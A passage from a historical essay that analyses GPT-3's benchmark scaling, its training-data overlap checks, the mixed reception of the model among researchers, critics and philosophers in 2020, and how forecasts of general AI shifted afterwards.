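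Dividing each gain by the number of doublings corrects for this:

| Few-shot test | Points per doubling, 6.7 to 13 billion | Points per doubling, 13 to 175 billion |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| SuperGLUE | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Random characters inserted | 17.2 | 10.6 |
| RTE | 11.7 | 3.3 |
| Two-digit addition | 46.0 | 11.8 (reached 100%) |
| Three-digit addition | 7.9 | 19.1 |
| Four-digit addition | 0.3 | 6.7 |
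| Two-digit multiplication | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| SAT analogies | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| ANLI round 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

On this measure, several scores that seem to jump at GPT-3 were rising more slowly than before. The score on the puzzle with inserted characters rose from 27.3% to 67.2%, but its gain per doubling fell, and RTE's gain per doubling fell by more than two-thirds. The figures for a single doubling are noisy, particularly for RTE, so small differences in the table mean little.

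Improvement did speed up on three- and four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, but the scores aren't enough to tell how it was spread between the two model sizes. Three-digit addition may have gained 19 points steadily with each doubling, or it could equally have stayed near 8% until 100 billion parameters and then shot up. If developers had trained models of intermediate size, they would have had several warnings in the first case and almost none in the second.

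Training a 50-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text would have helped to tell these possibilities apart, but it would have needed nearly 30% as much compute as GPT-3. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose by 44 points in less than one doubling of model size, which makes a sudden rise in three-digit addition plausible but doesn't establish it.

GPT-3's scores on SAT analogies show a different pattern. The test used 374 old questions from the US college entrance exam, each asking which of five pairs of words has the same relationship as a given pair. GPT-3 scored 65.2% with 20 examples, above the 57% average for college applicants. Without examples it scored 53.7%, only a point more than the 13-billion-parameter model. Examples raised GPT-3's score by 11.5 points and the smaller model's by less than one, so almost all the benefit of the extra size came from GPT-3's better use of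 examples. This fits the paper's hypothesis better than the arithmetic scores do, since arithmetic improved greatly even without examples. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly 76.9% of the time without examples, more often than any smaller model did with them.

### Tests that size and examples barely improved

On some tests, GPT-3 was hardly better than models a tenth of its size or smaller. The clearest failure was on WiC, where GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the test set with 32 examples, no better than chance, while fine-tuned BERT scored 69.6%. Brown and colleagues tried several wordings of the question, and none worked well. Another prompt might still have worked, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-3 lacks the ability.

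GPT-3 was also far behind fine-tuned systems on several reading tests. It scored 46.8% on the RACE dataset's multiple-choice questions from Chinese high-school English exams, compared with 90.0% for the best system. That was only 1.7 points more than the 13-billion-parameter model. On DROP, which asks for counting and simple sums based on a passage, GPT-3 scored 36.5 F1, compared with 89.1 for the best system.

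Brown and colleagues noticed that many of GPT-3's weak results came from tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. GPT-3 reads from left to right, and they suggested, but did not test, that a model like BERT, which uses the words on both sides of a position, might do better. If they are right, these failures come from the model's design, and a larger model might not fix them.

The paper's remaining tests have no scores. GPT-3 wrote plausible sentences using invented words, such as "Burringo" for a fast car, when given their definitions. It also corrected most of a short list of ungrammatical sentences, although it changed the meaning of one by dropping the word "cheap". Brown and colleagues report that they did not select the best outputs, but a handful of examples from one model cannot show how either skill grew with model size.

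### Overlap with the training data

GPT-3 learned from a large sample of the web, which contains many published test questions, so a high score might reflect answers it had already seen. Brown and colleagues tried to remove these questions from the training data, but a bug left some in. Training GPT-3 again would have cost too much, so they measured how the remaining questions affected its scores.

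For each test they made a "clean" version without any question that shared a long run of words, usually 13, with the training data. They then compared GPT-3's score on the clean version with its score on the full test. In a quarter of the tests, more than half of the questions overlapped, but most scores hardly changed:

- **LAMBADA.** GPT-3 scored 86.0% on the clean questions and 86.4% on all of them. The appendix counts 43% of the questions as overlapping and 57% as clean, so the 57% overlap that "Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization" attributes to GPT-3's developers seems to be the wrong column of the table.
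- **PIQA.** On this test of everyday physics, the check flagged 29% of the questions, and the clean score was 3 points lower. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop. Since it had much less room to memorise, the team suspected that the overlapping questions were simply easier, but could not prove it.
- **Winograd schemas.** The team found 132 of the 273 schemas in the training data, in a different format. The clean score was 2.6% lower.
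- **Reading tests.** The check flagged more than 90% of the questions in three datasets. In every case the team inspected, GPT-3 had seen the passage but not the questions or answers.

The team left out the Children's Book Test and four language-modelling datasets based on Wikipedia, because the training data contained almost all of them.

The comparison could miss some memorisation if the clean questions happened to be easier than the rest, because that would raise the clean score and hide the benefit of having seen the others. Brown and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened on so many tests at once, and the small models, which can memorise less, showed similar differences. The apparent jumps also remain on the clean questions, where GPT-3 scored 71.5% in RTE and 40.5% in ANLI's third set, about the same as on the full tests.

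GPT-3 might have memorised sums from its training data, so the team searched the data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems it had tested, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus". It found 17 (0.8%), and 2 of 2,000 subtraction problems. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating.

The search would have missed sums laid out in other ways, such as in a table. But there are a million ways to pick two numbers below 1,000, and GPT-3 got about 80% of a random sample right, so it would have needed to memorise several hundred thousand sums. Two-digit addition has only 10,000 possible problems, and the team did not report a search for those. Memorisation could therefore have contributed to the earlier jump, between 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, though it is a poor explanation for the later one.

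## Summer and autumn 2020: how researchers and critics received GPT-3

OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, without a blog post or press campaign. Over the next ten months, researchers, journalists and philosophers studied GPT-3's test scores or tried the model themselves, and they disagreed about whether anything surprising had happened. Much of the disagreement arose because they were judging different things. They argued mostly about the scores and about the model's flexibility, the range of tasks it could attempt from a prompt. Few people discussed the loss, and hardly anyone thought the architecture was new.

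### "A disappointing paper"

Within days, a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist criticised the paper on Tumblr and then on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI. The LessWrong version was titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". Nostalgebraist worked in machine learning and ran a chatbot built on GPT-2.

The first complaint, from nostalgebraist, was that OpenAI's new model deserved the name GPT-3 no more than Megatron-LM, T5 or Turing-NLG did. GPT-2 had shown what a much bigger Transformer could do before people knew, but by 2020, nostalgebraist argued, everyone knew, and other groups had already built models bigger than GPT-2.

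In the post, nostalgebraist also criticized GPT-3's scores, which were well below those of the best fine-tuned systems on SuperGLUE, and doubted that few-shot prompting would be useful in practice. Spending a few days preparing labelled examples usually gave better results than any method that did without them. Few-shot prompting replaced that work with a search for the right prompt, gave worse answers, and needed far more compute.

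One critic, nostalgebraist, questioned whether GPT-3 was learning from the examples in its prompt. On SuperGLUE, one example helped but more added fairly little, which did not look like progressive learning. The results on the word puzzle with inserted characters were more impressive, but they did not change nostalgebraist's mind. The critic also thought the arithmetic tests were badly designed for showing whether the model learned from examples. If GPT-3 had already learned ordinary addition from its training text, it should not need 50 examples to recognise it. The other possibility was that it was using the examples to work out the rules of an unfamiliar formal system. That would be a remarkable kind of general reasoning, and nostalgebraist doubted it. To find out, the critic suggested testing the model on made-up arithmetic, in which familiar symbols have new meanings.

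OpenAI's own scores give some support to the first explanation, at least for easy sums, since GPT-3 got most two-digit additions right when the prompt contained no examples.

In the same post, nostalgebraist also praised GPT-2 for understanding language in ways that benchmarks hardly measured, and complained that OpenAI had neglected its most interesting experiment, in which GPT-3 used invented words correctly in all six attempts. In the comments, nostalgebraist reported regularly seeing GPT-2 do somewhat similar tricks, and was surprised mainly that few-shot arithmetic had needed such a large model.

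Many readers voted the post down, and the replies were often critical. In the comment with the most votes, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that GPT-3 had confirmed a familiar but untested prediction. Another commenter said this mattered because they had already known that larger Transformers gave more impressive results, but "didn't quite believe it, deep down", and had expected some hidden obstacle to stop the trend.

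A user called dxu asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters. Nostalgebraist answered that it would be better at language modelling, improve by a similar amount on other tasks, and still fall far short of fine-tuned systems. All of that was right, but nostalgebraist gave the answer after seeing the results, and dxu objected that it amounted to saying that existing trends would continue to some unknown degree. According to dxu, nobody could have predicted the shape of the curves for individual tests.

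They also read those curves differently. dxu listed tests on which scores rose little among the small models and then jumped with GPT-3, and suggested that tests still flat at 175 billion parameters might jump later. nostalgebraist saw mostly noise in the curves. Each was right about some of the tests. CB and RTE, both on dxu's list, are small and noisy, but noise cannot explain the jump in three-digit addition.

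Some readers were surprised by more than the trend. One, who had repeatedly failed to get GPT-2 to do basic arithmetic, had thought scaling was unlikely to lead to superintelligence but now thought it likely. Another, who had read only praise of GPT-3, was surprised that it had not beaten the best system on SuperGLUE.

### Gwern and the abilities that benchmarks missed

The praise had come from Gwern, whose essay "The Scaling Hypothesis" complained that GPT-3's announcement "appears to have sunk almost without a trace". (Gwern has since revised the essay, so not all of its present wording dates from 2020.) Gwern criticized the architecture even more harshly than nostalgebraist had, calling it "magnificently obsolete". The essay also agreed that standard benchmarks failed to capture what was interesting about language models, but it concluded that GPT-3 was a turning point.

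One of the two things that surprised Gwern was that scaling still worked. Gwern knew the scaling-law papers, but thought the results of Meena, Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG suggested that the curves had begun to bend, and that models much beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. A loss that followed the trend could therefore still surprise someone who knew the trend but doubted it would last. The doubt was reasonable, since Kaplan and colleagues had themselves predicted that the trend would break down somewhere near GPT-3's scale.

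The other surprise was what Gwern called meta-learning. GPT-3 had apparently learned how to learn new tasks from its prompt, though nobody had designed it to. Gwern considered this more important than any single score. Gwern argued that the results on Penn Treebank and LAMBADA would not lead a reader to expect GPT-3's poems, jokes and mostly working programming tutorials. The few-shot results might, but only if the reader already thought meta-learning was important. Gwern suggested that researchers devise new benchmarks for this flexibility.

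The essay suggested how such an ability could grow out of predicting text. Early in training, a model improves most by learning crude regularities such as common letters and spellings. Later gains come from rarer, harder cases and barely change the average loss. Suppose one model picks "he" or "she" at random after a person's name and another always gets it right. A reader would notice the difference at once, yet Gwern estimated that it changes the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Reasoning errors might account for even less of the loss, so a model could get much better at reasoning while its average loss hardly changed.

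Gwern then argued that networks are "lazy", in that they memorise while memorising is easy. A table of sums is easier to learn than a procedure for addition, but the web contains too many sums to store, so at some point the procedure becomes the easier way to predict them. The same could happen with tasks. If the training text demonstrates a huge number of slightly different tasks, a general method for working out the task from the preceding text may become easier to learn than a separate method for each. Gwern guessed that GPT-2 was too small, or had been trained too briefly, to learn such a general method.

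This mechanism is plausible, but Gwern proposed it after seeing the result, and it does not imply that the change should occur at any particular model size. Gwern asks in the essay whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did, and answers, "Not that I know of."

In the essay, Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.30, so the fall was about 25%. Gwern then asked what a further cut of about 30% might bring, given how much a 50% cut had brought. With the units corrected, that further cut would be slightly larger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The correction strengthens Gwern's main point, because the change in abilities came with an even smaller change in loss than the essay claimed.

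### July: public demonstrations and Altman on the hype

That summer, OpenAI began to give selected outsiders access to GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets their programs send prompts to a model on the company's computers. People quickly began publishing their experiments, as links collected by Colin Allen show. Kevin Lacker gave GPT-3 a Turing test on 6 July, and three days later Arram Sabeti described it as eerily good at writing almost anything.

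Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, an industry column in an academic journal, samples eight headlines from the press coverage that followed. ZDNet wrote on 1 June that GPT-3 hinted at the limits of language models. The other seven headlines run from 20 July to 26 August, starting with MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, whose full title adds "and completely mindless". Eight headlines are a small sample, but the seven-week gap fits Gwern's description of a quiet release.

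Almost all this excitement was about GPT-3's flexibility. Dale lists poetry, chess, arithmetic and writing web page code from plain English descriptions, and calls some of them "quite surprising". The GPT-3 paper's benchmarks had not tested most of these uses.

Demonstrations are weak evidence of how well a model works, because people share the best ones. For example, the Guardian published an essay under GPT-3's name that combined the best parts of eight versions the model had generated. Dale also cites an estimate from Gwern that accounts for this kind of selection. Gwern had to read about 100 samples of GPT-2's fiction to find one worth showing to others, but only about five of GPT-3's. This is one person's rough estimate and depends on careful prompting, but it suggests that selection alone does not explain the improvement.

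Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to lower expectations. "The GPT-3 hype is way too much", he wrote on Twitter in July, adding that the model had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes. He was judging the model's reliability and did not say whether OpenAI had expected its abilities. He could have found the results surprising and still thought that other people were exaggerating them.

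The API also changed the argument about usefulness. nostalgebraist later explained having written the May post on the assumption that few-shot learning was a demonstration, and that OpenAI could not seriously mean it as a practical method. By December, Dale could list companies using GPT-3 to write emails, advertisements and job descriptions. These products suited an unreliable model because a person could reject or edit each draft before using it. Dale advised against using GPT-3 where the truth of the output mattered.

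### The sceptics and the problem of prompting

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published the best-known criticism, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, in MIT Technology Review on 22 August. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. Each test was the beginning of a short story that GPT-3 had to continue. In one, "you" pour a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In its continuation of another, a lawyer with stained trousers decided to wear a bathing suit to court.

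Marcus and Davis granted that GPT-3 was fluent. Its errors didn't surprise them, because Marcus had described the same kinds of error in GPT-2 in February 2020. They thought the larger model had helped "only a bit", and that GPT-3 still learned how people use words without learning about the world.

The obvious objection is that the prompts did not ask for a correct answer. If someone in a story absentmindedly mixes two liquids, can't smell the result and drinks it, the story sounds like one about poisoning, so a death is a reasonable continuation. Summers-Stay made a similar point by comparing GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character. Marcus and Davis anticipated the objection and reported that GPT-3 got the juice question right when the prompt presented it as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They replied that a user can't know in advance which wording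 will work.

That answer is a good reason not to trust GPT-3, but a weaker reason to think it lacked the ability. The corrected prompt is not strong evidence for the ability either, because there were only two choices and guessing would have been right half the time. WiC, the test of word meanings, is a better example. None of OpenAI's own prompts had worked on it, but a commenter on nostalgebraist's post reported that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap just by rewriting the prompt. So a failed prompt did not prove that GPT-3 lacked an ability, and even its developers could not reliably find a prompt that would reveal it.

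Marcus and Davis also gave no error rate. Their article describes six failures and one success, links to the full list of experiments, and does not give GPT-2's failure rate on the same tests. It therefore shows that GPT-3 made elementary mistakes, but not how much it had improved on GPT-2. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, replied that nobody was claiming GPT-3 had completed the project of AI, and that ten times as much data would probably remove such errors.

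*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a question about a spurious correlation that GPT-3 had previously answered with rambling nonsense but now gave the same sensible answer to every time. Its author then retried some of Marcus and Davis's prompts. These results are poor evidence about the 2020 model, because by 2022 OpenAI was offering versions that it had trained further to follow instructions.

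Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more fundamental argument in "Climbing towards NLU", which they wrote before GPT-3 came out. ACL 2020, the main conference on computational linguistics, named it best theme paper in July. Bender and Koller distinguished form, the written or spoken signs of a language, from meaning, which they defined as the relation between those signs and something outside language, such as a speaker's intent. They argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning because its training data contains only the signs.

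They illustrated this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it cannot give useful advice.

This argument sets no limit on how high a text-only model could score on a test. The octopus fools its correspondent for a long time, so Bender and Koller could accept every result in the GPT-3 paper without being surprised or changing their minds. For the same reason, the argument is of little use as a forecast. It predicts failure in situations unlike anything in the training text, but for a model trained on much of the web, that text includes many descriptions of bears.

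### The philosophers

On 30 July the philosophy website Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a collection of nine short essays by Zimmermann, Askell and others. Several of the philosophers distinguished the kinds of surprise more carefully than the news coverage did.

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, said that GPT-3 "contains no major new technology" and was a scaled-up GPT-2. He saw its conversation and writing as a highly polished version of what GPT-2 already did. But he called it one of the most interesting and important AI systems ever produced, because it showed "hints of general intelligence" across many domains and could learn tasks from a few examples.

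Chalmers's own example was a puzzle from his student days: if "abc" changes to "abd", what does "iijjkk" change to? A fellow student, Melanie Mitchell, had spent years writing a program called Copycat to solve such puzzles. In 2020 she tried them on GPT-3, which gave reasonable answers such as "iijjll". It was not as good as Copycat, but nobody had built it for the purpose. Chalmers thought human-level AI was probably still decades away, but he was fascinated by the possibility of reaching it by a "mindless" route, training a system only to predict text.

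Amanda Askell, a philosopher at OpenAI and one of the GPT-3 paper's authors, also picked out in-context learning as the interesting part. She compared fine-tuning to cramming for one exam, and in-context learning to walking into a series of exams and doing fairly well after reading the instructions and some sample questions. She had invented a language, "Roish", and GPT-3 identified its rule from examples. Askell asked whether this was real generalisation or a combination of patterns the model had seen before, and said she had begun to doubt that the two were easy to separate.

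Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge, wrote that GPT-3 was not hugely novel even by the standards of current AI, but that talking to it felt "radically different" from talking to GPT-2. Carlos Montemayor was less impressed, arguing that genuine communication depends on shared attention to the world, which GPT-3 was far from having. None of these contributors dismissed GPT-3's abilities because it lacked a new architecture, unlike nostalgebraist, who thought that scaling up a known design was an advance only the first time.

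### The NeurIPS referees and the best paper award

The four anonymous referees who reviewed Brown and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, all saw merit in it but disagreed about how novel it was.

| Referee | On what was new or surprising | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doing a language task without fine-tuning was "definitely novel and in my opinion unforeseen" | None of substance |
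| 2 | The few-shot method was impressive but "not novel per se", because GPT-2 had used it | Prompts have room for few examples when the texts are long |
| 3 | Either the models reasoned surprisingly well or the tests were too easy | Few laboratories could reproduce the work |
| 4 | The gains were "not that surprising", because the model used more data, parameters and compute | Few scientific insights |

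The first referee's point about the result is compatible with the second's point about the method, because OpenAI had put examples in GPT-2's prompts but had not shown that examples could replace fine-tuning. The third referee also called some of the results "fairly predictable", but only for someone who had already seen the first few tables. Predicting results from those tables is much easier than predicting them before the model existed.

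The fourth referee's reasoning is the weakest of the four, because more parameters and data explain why GPT-3 should do better than GPT-2, but not why examples should help it so much. The same referee asked whether better language modelling implied better numerical or causal reasoning, a question that someone who found the results predictable should have been able to answer.

The meta-reviewer thought the novelty of the work by Brown and colleagues lay in its strong results on diverse tasks with few or no examples. The meta-reviewer considered the scientific insights limited and the contribution "largely engineering", but recommended acceptance.

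The five-member NeurIPS awards committee was more enthusiastic. In December, it gave best paper awards to three of the year's 9,467 submissions, including the GPT-3 paper. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2020 award recipients* (NeurIPS, 2020), the committee described GPT-3's competitive few-shot performance without additional training as "a very surprising result". It was therefore surprised by both the scores and the way GPT-3 achieved them. It presented scale as the means and did not mention the model's loss.

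The word "surprising" is limited evidence that the committee's members were surprised, because their criteria included whether a paper was "creative and unexpected". Still, they were established researchers who had read the referees' reports, and they made this judgement after months of public demonstrations had made GPT-3 familiar.

### The October workshop and the AI Index

On 14 October, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. They included computer scientists, linguists, philosophers and political scientists. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021), participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities, including learning new tasks from examples, came merely from making the model and its training data larger.

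One participant said that the growth of abilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics" in its stability. People at the meeting thus described the growth as both remarkable and regular, which is consistent if they were struck by how much scale alone could achieve and found the shape of the curve regular. But the comparison with physics fits the loss better than the test scores, many of which rose unevenly. Tamkin and colleagues listed why performance improves with scale, and the limits of that improvement, among the questions for future research.

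Participants disagreed about whether GPT-3 understood language. Some said that to understand language, a model must grasp cause and effect or handle rare but important cases. Others replied that understanding comes in degrees, or that it hardly matters for doing a task. They mentioned a man who had won the French Scrabble championship without speaking French.

In March 2021, the AI Index (2021), Stanford's annual survey of the field, described the effect of scale in similar terms. It said the increase in size "leads to surprising behavior" because GPT-3 could do tasks it had not been explicitly trained on, with few or no examples, and that this behaviour was "mostly absent" in GPT-2. The second claim is too strong, since OpenAI's figures show that examples already helped the model closest to GPT-2 in size, though much less than they helped GPT-3. The AI Index also dated GPT-3's unveiling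 to July, when the public demonstrations began, rather than May, when the paper was released.

The workshop report and the AI Index are not independent verdicts on GPT-3. Jack Clark co-wrote both the GPT-3 paper and the workshop report, and he co-directed the AI Index. Deep Ganguli worked on the workshop report and the AI Index. The workshop's rules also kept speakers anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many of those who found the results remarkable had helped to produce them. The NeurIPS award carries more weight as an institutional judgement because nobody on its committee was an author of the GPT-3 paper.

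### Recollections from 2022 and 2024

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Gwern recalled that disappointment "was the consensus" when GPT-3 came out, and cited nostalgebraist's post as an example. Gwern wrote that half a year after the release, researchers were rushing to explain that they had predicted it all along.

The texts from 2020 do not support the first claim. On LessWrong, many readers voted nostalgebraist's post down, and the most popular reply disagreed with it. nostalgebraist had written the post to counter hype, and so expected other people to be impressed. Gwern's own 2020 essay described "remarkably little interest" from researchers and some dismissive comments, rather than disappointment. Few people outside the field had an opinion. The editor of Daily Nous later recalled that most of the site's readers had not heard of GPT-3 in July 2020. LessWrong's users take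 rapid AI progress more seriously than most people do, so their votes do not show what language researchers thought that May. But the surviving evidence fits a mixture of indifference and disagreement better than a consensus.

Gwern's second claim is half right. The fourth NeurIPS referee called the gains unsurprising once GPT-3 was famous. But the awards committee, the workshop participants and the AI Index all called them surprising or remarkable, when they could easily have claimed to have expected them. And nostalgebraist was unimpressed from the first days, before anyone had a reason to pretend they had seen GPT-3's success coming.

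Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was working at Tesla in 2020, also looked back on the GPT-3 paper in 2024, in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. He remembered that around 2011, AI seemed to be limited by a lack of better ideas, and he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times larger. The paper made him realise that this had "flipped", and that simply training a bigger model would improve performance on many practical tasks.

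Karpathy was recalling this four years later, after the industry had spent billions of dollars on the same idea. OpenAI had also made the claim when it announced GPT-2. Karpathy's account resembles the LessWrong reader's admission of not having believed in scaling "deep down". Both had access to the prediction before May 2020, but neither was convinced until they saw GPT-3's results.

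## 2020 and 2021: what forecasters expected before and after GPT-3

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of few-shot learning before May 2020. Gwern, who had followed OpenAI's language models closely, called GPT-3's meta-learning unpredicted. People wrote down other expectations about GPT-3, and after its release some of them changed when they expected human-level AI.

### Forecasts from before May 2020

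On 21 March 2019, five weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a LessWrong user listed predictions about a future GPT-3. The user scored them when the GPT-3 paper came out.

| Question | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| When will it appear? | 2020 | May 2020 |
| Will OpenAI publicise it? | Not until 2021 | OpenAI posted the paper in May 2020 |
| How many parameters? | 100 billion to 1 trillion | 175 billion |
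| What training data? | 400 GB of text, plus pictures | 570 GB of filtered web text, plus books and Wikipedia, but no pictures |
| What will it do? | Translate, draw pictures from text and describe pictures, at 70% of human performance | Text only |

The forecaster got the year and the size right. The low end of the predicted range was 65 times the size of GPT-2, but this was consistent with recent growth. GPT-2 was about 13 times as large as GPT-1, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and at the same pace models would have passed 100 billion parameters in the first half of 2020. The forecast of abilities was much worse. It included translation, which GPT-2 had already attempted, but nothing about learning from examples in a prompt.

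In a 2016 survey, AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. After ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that their median dates had been about right overall. But an expert could predict a date well without any idea of how AI would reach the milestone.

### What people at OpenAI say they expected

Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, gave an account soon after its release. In a talk recorded in August 2020, Brown (2020), in *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*, said that the project had tested three predictions:

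- Loss would keep following the curve as models grew.
- In-context learning would improve with model size.
- Models with lower loss would do better on many other tasks.

He traced the first two to the January scaling-law paper, including its appendix on how loss falls with a token's position in the text. The third came from GPT-2, whose developers had little evidence for it and, by his account, were hinting at it. Together, the three convinced OpenAI to pay for a much larger model.

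Brown had put the chance that loss would stay on the curve at about 60%. He said the physicists who worked on the scaling laws were more confident because they trusted straight lines more. He gave no odds for the other two predictions and no figure for how much examples should help. He also said he did not know why GPT-3 was no better than guessing on some tests of whether one statement follows from another.

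Brown gave his 60% figure after the results were known, but it is believable because someone exaggerating their foresight would be unlikely to admit to 40% doubt. It means that one of the people building GPT-3 thought even its loss might well miss the forecast. The GPT-3 paper credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting continued gains from a giant model, which fits Brown's account, but that credit does not mention in-context learning. Neither source shows that anyone at OpenAI expected a particular score, such as 80% on three-digit addition.

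In a 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said he had held the same view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it, he argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, such as computing power, plentiful and varied data, long training and an objective that keeps working at larger scales. He said the document was about AI in general, not language models in particular.

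Amodei also remembered giving GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices. The model continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line to numbers it had never seen. "Not great, but it does it", he told Patel. If he remembers correctly, someone at OpenAI had seen in-context learning on an unfamiliar problem a year or more before GPT-3. He said he had been 50% confident in scaling in 2019, though he did not make clear how far scaling would have to go.

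Amodei gave this account from memory more than six years later, and he now runs Anthropic, whose business depends on scaling. At least one date is wrong, since he said GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the 2017 document, but OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) nevertheless judges that he was not rewriting his past views to fit later events. Even if accurate, his account describes a general belief in scaling and early signs of the ability, but no forecast of how strong it would become.

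### How far beliefs moved in 2020

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, asked forecasters when a first, fairly weak form of general AI would appear. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* puts the early-2020 forecast at around 2051 (the Lifeboat Foundation reposted the article's opening in July 2023). The other figures here come from April 2022 comments in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022).

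| Time of forecast | Median date for general AI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 |
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| November 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| April 2022 | 2036 |

If all five figures belong to the same question, the median moved nearly two decades closer in the months around GPT-3's release, then moved most of the way back. GPT-3's results did not change between August 2020 and October 2021, so the move back must have had other causes. One commenter asked whether forecasters had been disappointed that OpenAI had not announced GPT-4.

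The group of forecasters also changed in April 2022, when 60 new people joined within a few days and increased the total by about 20%. The question required only that a single system do four tasks. A commenter in the same discussion warned that AI could already nearly do all four, and that a system that passed would still fall far short of automating all human work.

Some people recorded how much their forecasts changed. After reading *GPT-3 Fiction Samples*, a collection of the model's writing, one reader moved from a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years to a 50% chance within 10. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan made a smaller change in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020). Irpan defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work. The date for a 10% chance of AGI moved from 2045 to 2035, and the date for a 50% chance moved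 from 2050 to 2045. The date for a 90% chance stayed at 2070. Irpan was revising a forecast from 2015, so GPT-3 can account for only part of a change that covers five years of AI progress.

In the same month, LessWrong users posted their own probability distributions in *Forecasting Thread* (2020). The combined forecast, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047, fifteen years after the Metaculus date. Most of the participants gave no earlier forecast to compare with, so the thread shows how they reasoned about GPT-3 better than how far it moved them:

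- One participant was impressed by GPT-3 and thought a larger version might soon answer prompts at close to human level, but expected it to lack long-term planning. This person considered AGI before 2025 very unlikely.
- Another thought that "lots of people have updated too much on GPT-3" and that current methods still lacked key insights.
- A third had made a forecast after reading a news article about GPT-3, but relied mainly on the age of the field. The rule was that AI research, which began in 1956, had a 50% chance of going on for at least as long again before reaching AGI. That gave a median of 64 years.

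According to *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, several participants also gave a real chance to AGI arriving simply from scaling up GPT-3.

People can reasonably expect AGI sooner after a result that was exactly on trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 if scaling keeps working and 10% if it stops. If they start out 60% sure that scaling will keep working, their overall chance is 34%:

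0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

GPT-3 then lands on the curve, and they become 90% sure:

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%

Their forecast has moved closer because a trend that might have stopped continued. The change in the Metaculus median and the reader whose forecast went from 40 years to 10 are therefore evidence that GPT-3 changed people's minds, but not that it departed from a trend.

### GPT-3 in Cotra's biological anchors report

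In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report is called the biological anchors report because Cotra used the human brain, among other things, to estimate how much computation such a system would need.

The report's central model first estimates the brain's computing speed, assumes neural networks are perhaps ten times less efficient, and converts the result into a number of parameters. It then uses scaling laws to estimate how many training examples a network of that size needs. Finally, it multiplies that number by the computation needed per example, which depends on what Cotra called the effective horizon length, or how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better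 or worse.

GPT-3 has the shortest horizon, because each token it predicts gives immediate feedback on whether a change to the model helped, and a person takes about a quarter of a second to process a token. A task in which the model must learn a new skill might need a horizon 100,000 times as long. With the same number of parameters and examples, training would then take 100,000 times as much compute. Someone who accepts this reasoning can be impressed by GPT-3 and still expect AI that does long tasks to be far off.

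The draft's 80% range for the number of parameters needed was 3 × 10^11 to 10^18. The low end was less than twice GPT-3's size, which implied a small chance that networks were already nearly large enough.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that her earlier report gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She wrote that report mainly between May 2019 and July 2020, with most of the work done before GPT-3 came out. She took GPT-3 into account in these forecasts, but the report doesn't show how much it changed them.

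### Extending GPT-3's scores to larger models

Cotra's model estimates how large a network must be, but not what scores to expect on the way there. Lukas Finnveden tried to forecast the scores from the GPT-3 paper. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, proceeded as follows:

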